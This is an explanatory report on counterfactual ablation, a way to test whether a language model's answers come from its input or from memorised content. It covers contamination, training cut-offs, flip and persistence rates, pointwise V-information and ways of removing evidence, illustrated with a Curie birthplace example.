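# Counterfactual ablation: testing whether a language model's answer comes from its input or from memorised content

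## What the test does

Counterfactual ablation tests whether a language model's answer comes from its input or from memorised content. A tester takes a question that the model answers correctly, removes or edits the material that the answer should depend on, asks the question again and compares the answers. A relevant change to the material should change the answer if the model worked it out from that material, but the answer may well stay the same if the model had met it in training. "Ablation" is a surgical term for removing tissue, and "counterfactual" refers to what the model would have answered if the input had been different.

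Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write a language model as a function, o = g(x₀, x₁, …, xₘ; θ), where the x's are the input tokens (words or pieces of words), θ is the model's parameters, or weights, and o is the output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. Anything specific in an answer, such as the name of a city, therefore has to come through the input or the weights. An outside tester usually cannot inspect a commercial model's weights but can rewrite its input at will, so counterfactual ablation varies x and holds θ fixed.

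Two other techniques have similar names. In interpretability research, which studies the insides of models, "counterfactual ablation" can mean replacing activations, the intermediate values a model computes between input and output. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe it as giving one component the value it would have had on a neutral variant of the input, one that lacks the information the task needs. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define "counterfactual memorisation" as the difference in performance on a document between models trained with that document and models trained without it. They trained 400 small models per dataset to estimate it. The test in this report edits the input, which requires neither access to activations nor retraining.

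### Four sources of a correct answer

Suppose a prompt contains this passage:

> Marie Skłodowska Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. In 1891 she moved to Paris to study physics.

A model is given a passage and asked, "According to the passage, in which city was Marie Skłodowska Curie born?" It answers "Warsaw". The passage is the *evidence*, the part of the input that a correct answer should depend on. In other tests the evidence is code or an image. The *cue* is everything else in the prompt that could identify the item or hint at its answer, such as a title, a project name or the wording of the question. Here the cue is the question, which is a strong cue because it contains a famous name.

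The model could have arrived at "Warsaw" in four ways:

1. It used the evidence, and took the city from the passage.
2. It recalled the specific item. Curie's biography is all over the web, and the model stored her birthplace in its weights during training. Such material is *memorised content*.
3. It guessed, from the cue or from a *general prior*, meaning what a model would guess from general knowledge or habit without having seen the specific item. Skłodowska is a Polish surname and Warsaw is Poland's largest city, so a model that had never met Curie could still get this right.
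4. It fetched the answer with a tool, such as a web search.

Recalling and guessing both draw on the model's weights, and they are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues compare the difference to the one psychologists draw between episodic memory of particular events and semantic memory of general knowledge. Developers want a model to have a good general prior, but it can spoil a test. On multiple-choice questions, a model may be able to guess from the answer options alone, which *BenchMarker* (2026) likens to students' exam tactics such as picking the odd one out.

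Models can often answer a surprising number of questions without the evidence. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about figures from scientific papers, also tests models with only the question and its six answer options. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without them. Random choice would give 16.7%. The above-chance score without images could come from the wording of the options, knowledge of biology or having read the papers. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), six frontier models guessed the answers to questions about documents they could not see, and they beat a coin toss on the yes/no and two-way questions. The paper attributes this to training data, but a good general sense of which answers are likely would also produce above-chance scores.

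Tools also complicate the test, because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of leakage when an agent searches the web during a test: search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. In one example, an agent was partway through reasoning about a medical question when it found the answer on the homework-help site Chegg, abandoned its reasoning and adopted that answer.

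In practice the four sources mix. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several agents without their search tools on questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search problems. The best agent still answered 44.5% within four attempts. When the agents had a search tool, more than half of their queries started from something in the model's own reasoning rather than from a page they had retrieved, so they were often checking an answer the model already had. Familiarity can also help a model use the evidence. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the real names, numbers and dates in Wikipedia passages with invented ones, and models then reasoned less accurately about the passages. Yet their wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones. Known material made the reasoning easier in some way that simple recall does not explain.

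### Why a score cannot separate them

A benchmark score is the share of answers a model gets right. A correct answer such as "Warsaw" counts the same whether the model read it in the input, remembered it, guessed it or looked it up, so the score doesn't show how the model got it. Two models can both score 80% and behave quite differently on a passage too new for either to have memorised.

The clearest case involves SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real bugs from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined several frontier models and found that, for some tasks, all of them could reproduce either the original human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem statement. Having seen a problem also made a model more likely to pass, because some of the tests require details that the task description leaves out. A model working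 only from the description could write a reasonable fix and fail. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. That rise could reflect a large gain in skill, a large gain in exposure, or some of each.

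A tester cannot easily look for the source more directly. Developers of closed models do not disclose their training data, so, as *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) notes, outsiders cannot check whether it included a given test item. The answers themselves provide little evidence. In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), detectors that looked for signs of memorisation token by token scored between 0.55 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that used the models' internal states scored 0.71 to 0.95, but outside testers of closed models do not have access to those states.

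Whether an answer comes from the input or from memory matters both to people who rely on evaluations and to people who act on a single output. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that developers, users and independent evaluators can all use evaluations to track what models can do and to inform decisions about using them. Those decisions are nearly always about material the model has not seen, such as next month's contracts or a company's private code, where recall doesn't help. A developer comparing two versions of a model can pick the wrong one if leaked test items account for the difference in their scores. A programmer who receives a model's report of a security flaw needs to know whether the model found the flaw in the code or recognised the project and remembered an old advisory, because the current version may no longer have that flaw. Recall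 is enough for someone who only wants to know where Curie was born.

### Contamination and the training cut-off

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It seldom involves bad intent. Developers train on text gathered from the web, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, which makes it hard for developers to find and exclude every copy. One defence is never to release the items. The US standards agency NIST does this in a programme it announced in July 2026, which scores models on datasets that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

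Contamination makes recall possible but does not show that it happened. A model may have seen an item in training without retaining anything usable, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that finding a question online does not prove that a model memorised it. A model may also answer an uncontaminated item without using the evidence it was given, because, as *LiveBrowseComp* notes, broad knowledge of the world can be enough to answer questions that were never in the training data.

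The *training cut-off* is the date after which nothing published was in the model's training data. This matters because a model cannot have memorised an item that did not exist yet. If the passage about Curie were instead about someone who first appeared in print after the cut-off, recall could not explain the model's answer, though guessing or searching still could.

Vendors' published cut-off dates need careful reading. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two for each model. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" is the end of the broader range of data used. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they are February and July 2025. A tester who wants items that the model cannot have memorised has to go by the later date, because the training data still includes some material from the five months in between.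 Other vendors date the stages of training separately. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) gives the example of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pre-training data (the bulk of the text) runs to September 2025 and whose post-training data (the later material that shapes its behaviour) runs to May 2026. The same review found no stated cut-off for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

A stated cut-off date can also be too early. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial facts month by month and looked for the point where accuracy falls to its final low level. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cut-off of GPT-6 Astra, but the model's accuracy did not reach that level until the questions for June. It is therefore sensible to leave a margin after the latest stated or measured date, although with frontier cut-offs in mid-2026 this leaves only a few months of usable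 material.

### The three changes to the input

With the birthplace passage in hand, a tester can make three changes while keeping the question word for word the same.

In a *removal run*, the tester deletes the evidence, blanks it out or replaces it with unrelated material, but keeps the cue. In the Curie example, the model receives the question without the passage. The run shows how well the model can answer using only the cue, its weights and any tools.

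An *answer-changing edit* is a small edit to the evidence that changes the correct answer. For example, the tester replaces "Warsaw" with "Lisbon" and changes nothing else. The correct answer is now "Lisbon", and "Warsaw" is the *original answer*, which was correct before the edit.

An *answer-preserving edit* changes how the evidence looks but not the correct answer. The passage might become "Paris was where Marie Skłodowska Curie went to study physics in 1891. Her birthplace, in 1867, was Warsaw."

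The table gives the answer to expect if the model relied on one source alone.

| Input | Uses the passage | Recalls the birthplace | Guesses from the name | Searches the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Removal run | No city, or a blind guess | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Answer-changing edit | Lisbon | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Answer-preserving edit | Warsaw | Warsaw, if recall survives the new wording | Warsaw | Warsaw |

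An ordinary benchmark has only the row for the original passage, where all four entries agree. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives the reasoning behind the two edits: a model that reasons from the question should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it under a paraphrase, while a model that relies on memory may do the reverse. Some models make mistakes on any unfamiliar wording, and without the answer-preserving edit for comparison, a tester could mistake that for sensitivity to the facts.

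When an edit changes the answer that a passage supports, what the model answers matters as well as whether its answer changed. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) edits passages to contradict a well-known fact. It counts an answer that matches the edited value as coming from the context, and one that matches the original value as coming from the model's prior. If the model gives a third answer, it has followed neither.

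The question includes the words "according to the passage" to remove some, though not all, of the doubt about why a model gives an answer that contradicts the passage. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. A model that answers "Warsaw" may have ignored the statement, or it may have read it and rejected it as false, which for many purposes is what a user would want. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that rephrasing the question could by itself shift a model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points.

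The table's columns for recalling, guessing and searching are almost the same, and no rewording will fix this. If the model still answers "Warsaw" after the edit to "Lisbon", the tester knows that the answer did not come from the edited passage, but not which of the three produced it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which edits linguistics puzzles in a similar way, notes that answers contradicting the edited text may be literal memories of the published solution or guesses based on better-known languages. Switching off the tools rules out searching. Separating recall from guessing requires *control items*, which are comparable passages about people whom the model cannot have memorised.

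The removal run also can't show which source the model used when the answer is in both the passage and the model's weights. The model will still answer "Warsaw" without the passage, even if it had been using the passage before.

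## What to measure, and why removal alone is not enough

Let c be the cue, e the evidence and y the correct answer. In the Curie example, c is the question, e is the passage and y is "Warsaw", so P(y | c, e) is the probability that the model answers "Warsaw" when given both the question and the passage. If a model returns the probabilities of its output tokens, a tester can calculate P(y | c, e) from them. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate it from the share of correct answers, either by asking the same question many times or by asking once about each of many items.

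### The evidence effect

The evidence effect is how far that probability falls when the tester removes the evidence and keeps the cue:

evidence effect = P(y | c, e) − P(y | c, no evidence)

The evidence effect can range from −1 to 1. A model that answers correctly 95% of the time with the passage and 10% without it has an evidence effect of 0.85. It is negative if the evidence makes a correct answer less likely, as a long and confusing document might. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on OmniVCBench with and without the images give an evidence effect of 0.226.

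*SCORE* (2026) applies the same subtraction to individual claims in the evidence. It splits the retrieved documents into claims, removes one claim at a time and records how far the model's confidence in its answer drops. It then divides the drop by the original confidence, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 counts the same as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

A large evidence effect shows that the model needed the evidence, but not how the model used it. Suppose a passage about Curie is followed by the question "In which city was the subject of this passage born?" The model cannot identify the subject without the passage, so the evidence effect will be close to 1. But the model may have taken only Curie's name from the passage and recalled the city from memory. The same can happen with code if a distinctive function name is enough to identify the project.

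### Flip rate and persistence rate

An answer-changing edit replaces e with e′, and the correct answer changes from y to y′. The tester then counts two shares over all the edited items:

flip rate = share of items on which the model answers y′, an estimate of P(y′ | c, e′)

persistence rate = share of items on which the model still answers y, an estimate of P(y | c, e′)

If the edit replaces "Warsaw" with "Lisbon", an answer of "Lisbon" counts towards the flip rate and "Warsaw" towards the persistence rate. A tester should report both rates, because they may not add up to 1 if the model answers "Paris" or declines to answer. The rates also work for the question about "the subject of this passage", because a model that took only the name from the passage will still answer "Warsaw".

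The persistence rate is similar to an earlier measure, the "memorisation ratio". *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the share of contradicted items on which a model keeps the answer it gave from prior knowledge. The memorisation ratio includes that answer even if it was wrong, while the persistence rate counts only the answer that the unedited evidence supported.

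A low persistence rate is weak evidence that a model read its input if it had not memorised the answer. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, small models hardly ever named a book's real author when the prompt stated a false one. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters also recalled 0% of the authors when the prompt contained no false statement. For capital cities, models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% without a false statement in the prompt, so memory did compete with context. A removal run on the same items measures this baseline recall.

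### Overdetermination

An event is overdetermined if it has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. The "but-for" test counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that overdetermining causes all fail this test, so by that standard neither rock broke the bottle. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes the more natural view that both played a causal role.

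A removal run tests whether the model would have given the same answer without the passage. When the answer is in both the passage and the model's weights, the model can still give it after the passage is removed, so the evidence effect is close to zero even if the model used the passage.

In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have had the same effect a moment later. A model may likewise take the city from the passage and use its memory only when there is no passage. Removing the passage leaves the answer unchanged in this case too, and also when the model ignores the passage and always answers from memory.

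Mueller writes about parts of a network, such as neurons and attention heads, rather than prompts. Researchers had already found preemption there, in "backup" heads that take over when an experimenter disables another head. No one had demonstrated strict overdetermination in large language models, and Mueller thinks causes in a network more often add up, so each has some measurable effect. The same may be true of prompts. If the model both reads the city in the prompt and already knows it, "Warsaw" could be slightly more likely than if the model only knows it. The evidence effect would then be positive but small, and easy to miss in the noise.

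The problem can also occur within the evidence. A passage might state that Curie was born in Warsaw and later that she left her native Warsaw at 24. Removing either claim alone would change little, so *SCORE*'s claim-by-claim method could give both a low contribution score.

One way to avoid overdetermination is to choose material on which memory should not help. *Load-Bearing Context* uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. It identifies words that appear in only one example and are needed to answer some question, then deletes that example. In a puzzle about Pali, deleting the only line that contains *hoti* ("is") removes information needed for two questions. Frontier models often answered correctly even after such deletions. They might have recalled the answers, guessed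 them, or inferred the missing forms from related words. *Load-Bearing Context* warns that where prior knowledge overlaps with the task, a deletion causes the model to rely on its memory instead, and the result cannot be interpreted.

Mueller's remedy for networks is to inject a cause where it was absent, as well as to remove it where it was present. Editing a passage to change the answer it gives does the same for a prompt. A model is very unlikely to have memorised "Lisbon" as Curie's birthplace or to guess it from her name, so if it answers "Lisbon", the answer came from the edited passage.

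### Two models that removal cannot tell apart

Suppose a tester runs two models on the same 100 items and gets these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the evidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correct without the evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Evidence effect | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Flip rate | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Persistence rate | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Any other response to the edited item | 0.05 | 0.05 |

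The removal run shows that memory or a general prior would be enough for either model to get 90 of the 100 right, but not that either model was reciting when it had the passage. The edits show which source each model follows when the two disagree. Model A nearly always follows the passage, while Model B usually keeps the original answer. Model A is therefore the better choice for answering questions about revised versions of well-known documents.

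The two runs are worth comparing item by item. Model B flipped on ten items and could not answer ten items without the evidence. If these are the same ten, Model B does use the passage when it has no memorised answer, and it may perform well on unfamiliar material. Its persistence on the items it could answer without the evidence would then be 85 out of 90, or 94%, which is more informative than the overall 0.85.

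Real models differ in this respect. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models factual questions, then reminded each model of its answer and showed it a sentence that gave a different answer. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the new answer on 83% of the questions it had first got wrong but on only 57% of those it had got right. For GPT-5.5, both figures were 98%.

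*HealthContradict* (2025), a study of conflicting biomedical information, compares a model's answers with and without context. Its rate of "over-reliance on parametric knowledge" is the share of questions answered wrongly without context that the model still answers wrongly when given correct context. A second rate covers answers that were right without context and become wrong when the context is misleading. That change is a failure in a medical setting, but a similar change counts as success in counterfactual ablation, which tests whether the model follows its input regardless of whether the input is true.

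### From the edited run back to the original

Even a flip rate of 0.93 does not prove that Model A took its original answers from the evidence. The edit creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory that the original item did not contain. A model could answer from memory and change its answer only when the passage contradicts it. It would then flip on almost every edited item, even though its original answers came from memory. Model B might use the original passages and fall back on memory only when a statement looks implausible.

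The outcome of a conflict also depends heavily on the instructions. Jeripity Venkata gave the same five models 100 questions, each with a one-sentence document that named a wrong answer. When told to use only the document, all five gave the document's answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document on 6% of items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 12%, Llama 4 Maverick on 51% and DeepSeek V3 on 71%. GPT-5.5 behaved like Model A under the first instruction and like Model B under the second, although its knowledge and reading ability had not changed.

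Smaller changes of wording can matter just as much. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital. The model then gave the real capital 0% of the time when they asked a plain question, but 95% of the time when they had it complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

Flip and persistence rates depend on both the model and the prompt, so a comparison between models needs the same wording for all of them. An explicit instruction such as "according to the passage" is usually better, although every model may then score close to 100% if the new answer is a single stated fact it can copy. Models have more room to differ on items whose answer must be inferred from the evidence.

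### Pointwise V-information

The evidence effect treats a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 the same as a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first doubles the probability and the second raises it by only about 6%. Measures from information theory use the ratio instead. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced one called pointwise V-information (PVI), where V stands for a family of models. V-usable information is the information that a given family of models can extract. The paper illustrates this with an encrypted review. In classical information theory, the encrypted review contains as much information about the reviewer's opinion as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an ordinary model can't use any of that information.

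For one item with input x and correct answer y, the formula is:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ [ P(y | x) / P(y | null input) ]

The null input is usually an empty string. PVI is measured in bits, and each bit represents a doubling of the probability. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with the input and 0.6 without it, the ratio is 1.5 and the PVI is 0.58 bits. If the probability without the input is 0.05 instead, the ratio is 18 and the PVI is 4.17 bits. The PVI is zero if the input makes no difference and −1 bit if it halves the probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the items with the lowest PVI in their datasets were mislabelled.

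In counterfactual ablation the cue stays in place, so the corresponding quantity is log₂ [ P(y | c, e) / P(y | c, no evidence) ]. For the overall rates of Models A and B, this gives log₂(0.95 / 0.90), or 0.08 bits, in both cases. Changing the scale does not solve overdetermination, because the measure still compares only the runs with and without the evidence. The ratio can also mislead when both probabilities are low. A rise from 0.001 to 0.02 gives 4.32 bits, although the model still gets the answer wrong 98% of the time.

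In the original definition, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model (train each a little further on the task) instead of prompting one model twice. One copy learns from inputs paired with their correct labels, and the other from the same labels paired with an empty string. The second copy can learn only how common each label is, so its probability for "Warsaw" would reflect how often "Warsaw" is the right answer in the dataset. Because it is never given a question, it cannot recall anything about a particular item.

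When a tester prompts a single model with and without the evidence, the denominator of the ratio includes everything that the cue can bring out of the model's weights. In the original set-up, the model got most low-PVI items wrong, and across three datasets the change from right to wrong came at about 0.5 bits. But a prompted model that has memorised the answers will score close to zero while getting nearly everything right.

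*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version that needs no fine-tuning. It gives one model two prompts, each with a few worked examples, but the second prompt leaves out the inputs and keeps only the labels. The values for individual items depend somewhat on the choice of examples. Between sets of examples, the median correlation was 0.71 and the mean 0.55, and in 23% of cases it was below 0.3. Averaging over several prompts is therefore safer than relying on one item's value from a single pair of prompts.

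Another ratio helps distinguish whether a model recalled or guessed an answer it gave without the evidence. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, divide the probability of a continuation after its own opening words by its average probability after many other openings from the training data. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because the name is a common placeholder. In tests on the LLaMA and OPT models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorised were merely common. On a small sample, the ratio also agreed fairly well with counterfactual memorisation, which requires retraining. A tester could adapt the idea to a removal run by comparing the probability of "Warsaw" after the question about Curie with its probability after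 the same question about other people with Polish surnames.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

PVI follows the probability of one answer. Du and colleagues look at the whole distribution of answers and ask how far a piece of context moves it. Their persuasion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the notation used here, with a running over all possible answers, it is:

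persuasion(e) = Σₐ P(a | c, e) · ln [ P(a | c, e) / P(a | c) ]

The score is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and a score of zero means the context changed nothing. In the formal definition, P(a | c) is an average over all the contexts the model might receive, but a tester can use the removal run as a simpler baseline.

The edited passage about Curie shows how the persuasion score separates the two models. Suppose that without the passage both models give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90, "Lisbon" 0.01 and everything else 0.09. With the original passage, both give 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, so each has a score of 0.02 nats. With the edited passage, Model A gives 0.02, 0.93 and 0.05, for a score of 4.11 nats, while Model B gives 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, for a score of 0.15 nats.

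The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts for the same question, weighted by how likely each context is:

susceptibility = Σₑ P(e) · persuasion(e)

With the formal baseline, this equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer. It is zero if no context makes any difference and highest when the context fully determines the answer. Because the average can include passages that contradict the model's stored answer, it can detect differences that a removal run misses.

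Du and colleagues calculated these scores for Pythia models, whose training text is public. They covered 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, with 50 real and 50 invented names for each and 600 short contexts. If stored knowledge makes a model's answers less sensitive to context, real names should have lower susceptibility than invented ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names had clearly lower susceptibility for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions and for 61 with yes/no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when the name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but only weakly (correlation −0.23). A low score for one question is therefore a poor guide to whether the model had memorised that fact.

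The persuasion score measures the size of a shift but not its direction. An edit that confused the model into answering "Kraków" could score as high as one that produced "Lisbon". Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fix this with a "targeted persuasion score". The tester chooses a target answer, and the score is how much closer the context brings the model's distribution to that target. In the simplest version, all other answers count as equally far from the target, so the distance to the target is 1 minus its probability. The score is then the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it. If the target is the correct answer, this is the evidence effect. If the target is y′ and the context is the edited passage, the score is P(y′ | c, e′) − P(y′ | c, no evidence). This is the flip probability corrected for how often the model would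 have given the new answer anyway. The correction is negligible for "Lisbon" but large for a yes/no question.

Other versions give partial credit for near misses, which suits numerical answers. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5 models nine positive reviews and one negative review of a film, and asked for a rating from 0 to 9. By the targeted score, the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. The models' actual ratings did not show this pattern.

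### Models that return only text

The information measures need the model's probabilities, and the targeted score also needs a finite list of possible answers. Many closed models return only text. For these models, the flip rate and the persistence rate are the best main measures, alongside accuracy with and without the evidence, because a tester can calculate all four by reading the answers.

Fouilhé and colleagues scored 31 open models in two ways, from the text they produced and from the probabilities of the two competing answers. The two methods agreed almost perfectly on how often a model gave the memorised answer, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.73 for the answer in the context, mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which a method that compares only two probabilities cannot detect. The text is therefore the better measure of how often a model gives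 the answer in the context.

A tester can estimate PVI for a closed model by repeating each question, but small samples make the estimate unstable. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time with the evidence, and the tester asks the question 20 times without it. Two correct answers give a PVI of 3.17 bits, one gives 4.17, and none gives infinity. The evidence effect for the same three outcomes is 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90.

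Jeripity Venkata sorted nearly 10,000 answers, at a cost of about $110, by searching each for the document's answer or the model's original one and putting the rest in a third group. DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer in 25.5% of one set of conversations, against at most 5.9% for the other models. The search ignored words of fewer than six letters to avoid accidental matches, so it would have found "Lisbon" but missed "Rome". A tester has to decide in advance how to count a reply such as "Warsaw, although the passage says Lisbon", which contains both answers and shows that the model kept its original answer despite reading the passage.

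## Removing the input

A removal run takes the evidence out of the input and keeps the cue. It shows which items a model can answer from memory or by guessing. The run takes little compute, so most of the work is deciding what to remove and what to compare the result with.

### What counts as evidence

In the Curie example the evidence is plainly the passage, but in other tasks the cue can also contain the answer. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of a bug report, but no code, and asked them to name the file that contained the bug. However, 135 of the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified contain the path to the right file, so a model could copy the answer. Liang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy without these reports.

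A text search for the answer in the rest of the prompt will catch leaks of this kind, but it won't catch a written case history from which a doctor could make the diagnosis without seeing the X-ray. The tester should remove such a history along with the image. The tester also has to turn off any search tools an agent has.

### Four ways to remove it

| Method | What the model receives in the Curie example | What can still help or mislead it |
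|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The question alone | The wording of the question, and the obvious gap |
| Blanking | The question and an empty passage | The length and surroundings of the gap |
| Swapping | The question and a passage about someone else | A rival answer in the new passage |
| Gradual revealing | The question and the first part of the passage | Any early words that identify the item |

The simplest way to remove the input is to delete the passage. However, the words "according to the passage" then refer to text that is missing from the prompt, which may itself change how the model answers.

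Blanking removes the evidence but shows where it was. In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues removed from a source file every function that the real bug fix had changed, and put a numbered marker in each gap. The model still had the functions' names, the bug report and the rest of the file, and a good programmer could infer a fair amount from these.

Swapping keeps the prompt looking normal, but the replacement can contain another answer. If the tester puts in a passage about Marconi, a model may answer "Bologna", which shows that it read the passage but not whether it knows where Curie was born. Such answers need to be counted separately. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) used related images, unrelated images and blank or noisy ones. Across 19,004 samples, 14 models that accept images answered confidently without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57.3% to 75.0%.

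Revealing the input gradually shows how little of it a model needs to answer. The tester might give the model the first 40% of a problem, then 60%, then 80%. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reveals the contents of bug reports in steps, from broad to specific.

Testing the same items with both deletion and swapping is a useful check. If a model scores about the same either way, the result probably does not depend on how unusual the prompt looks with its input missing.

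### Whether the model may decline

A model whose input has been removed can decline to answer, guess, or answer as though nothing were missing. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without including an image or mentioning that one was missing. Frontier models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a "mirage". The rate counts confident descriptions regardless of accuracy, so it measures willingness to answer rather than recall.

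The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on three multiple-choice benchmarks without the images. They either left the images out silently or told the model that they were missing and asked it to guess. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it scored higher with silent removal in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as though it had an image. They did not test that mechanism, and the instruction to guess may simply have led the model to reason differently. Either way, benchmark designers who used guessing prompts to find and remove questions answerable without images will have missed some.

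Removing the input without saying so in the prompt is the better main run, partly because it keeps the prompt closest to the original. Declined answers should have their own column in the results. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 50, its accuracy is 40%, but it was right on 80% of the questions it attempted and may be able to answer some of the others. A second run that asks for a best guess can show how many.

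### What to compare the score with

A model's score without the evidence is hard to interpret unless the tester knows what a model with no relevant memory would score. The lowest baseline is chance. Asadi and colleagues report a "mirage score", which is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them, but it does not correct for chance. On a benchmark of yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them, scoring about 50%, would have a mirage score of about 0.71.

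The table gives GPT-5.1's results on three benchmarks. The last column subtracts chance from both accuracies before dividing.

| Benchmark | Answer options | Correct with images | Correct without images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 5 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 5 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

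Even with the correction, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its above-chance accuracy without images. But the correction changes one of the paper's main claims, that models' accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 22.9 points above chance without images, and the images added another 28.1 points.

If some answers are more common than others, a better baseline is the score for always giving the most common one. When 60% of the answers in a yes/no dataset are "yes", a model can score 60% without knowing anything about the items.

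The chance and most-common-answer baselines both ignore what the remaining input legitimately suggests. A tester can estimate this by giving people the same input, such as the question about Curie without the passage, and measuring how well they answer. However, people answer one question at a time and don't see patterns that run through thousands of items. A small model trained on the dataset with the evidence removed can find those patterns.

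An average can also hide large differences between kinds of question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which covers ten kinds of image question, having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the kind.

### Patterns in the dataset

Researchers removed evidence from models' inputs well before memorised benchmarks became a common worry. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argued that the answer should depend on both sentences, but in the Stanford dataset SNLI it often did not.

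The wording of the hypotheses often revealed the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives an example in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradictory hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Writers often produced a contradiction by adding "not", and a statement that might be true by adding a purpose, such as providing for a family. A simple classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis got 67.0% right, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels.

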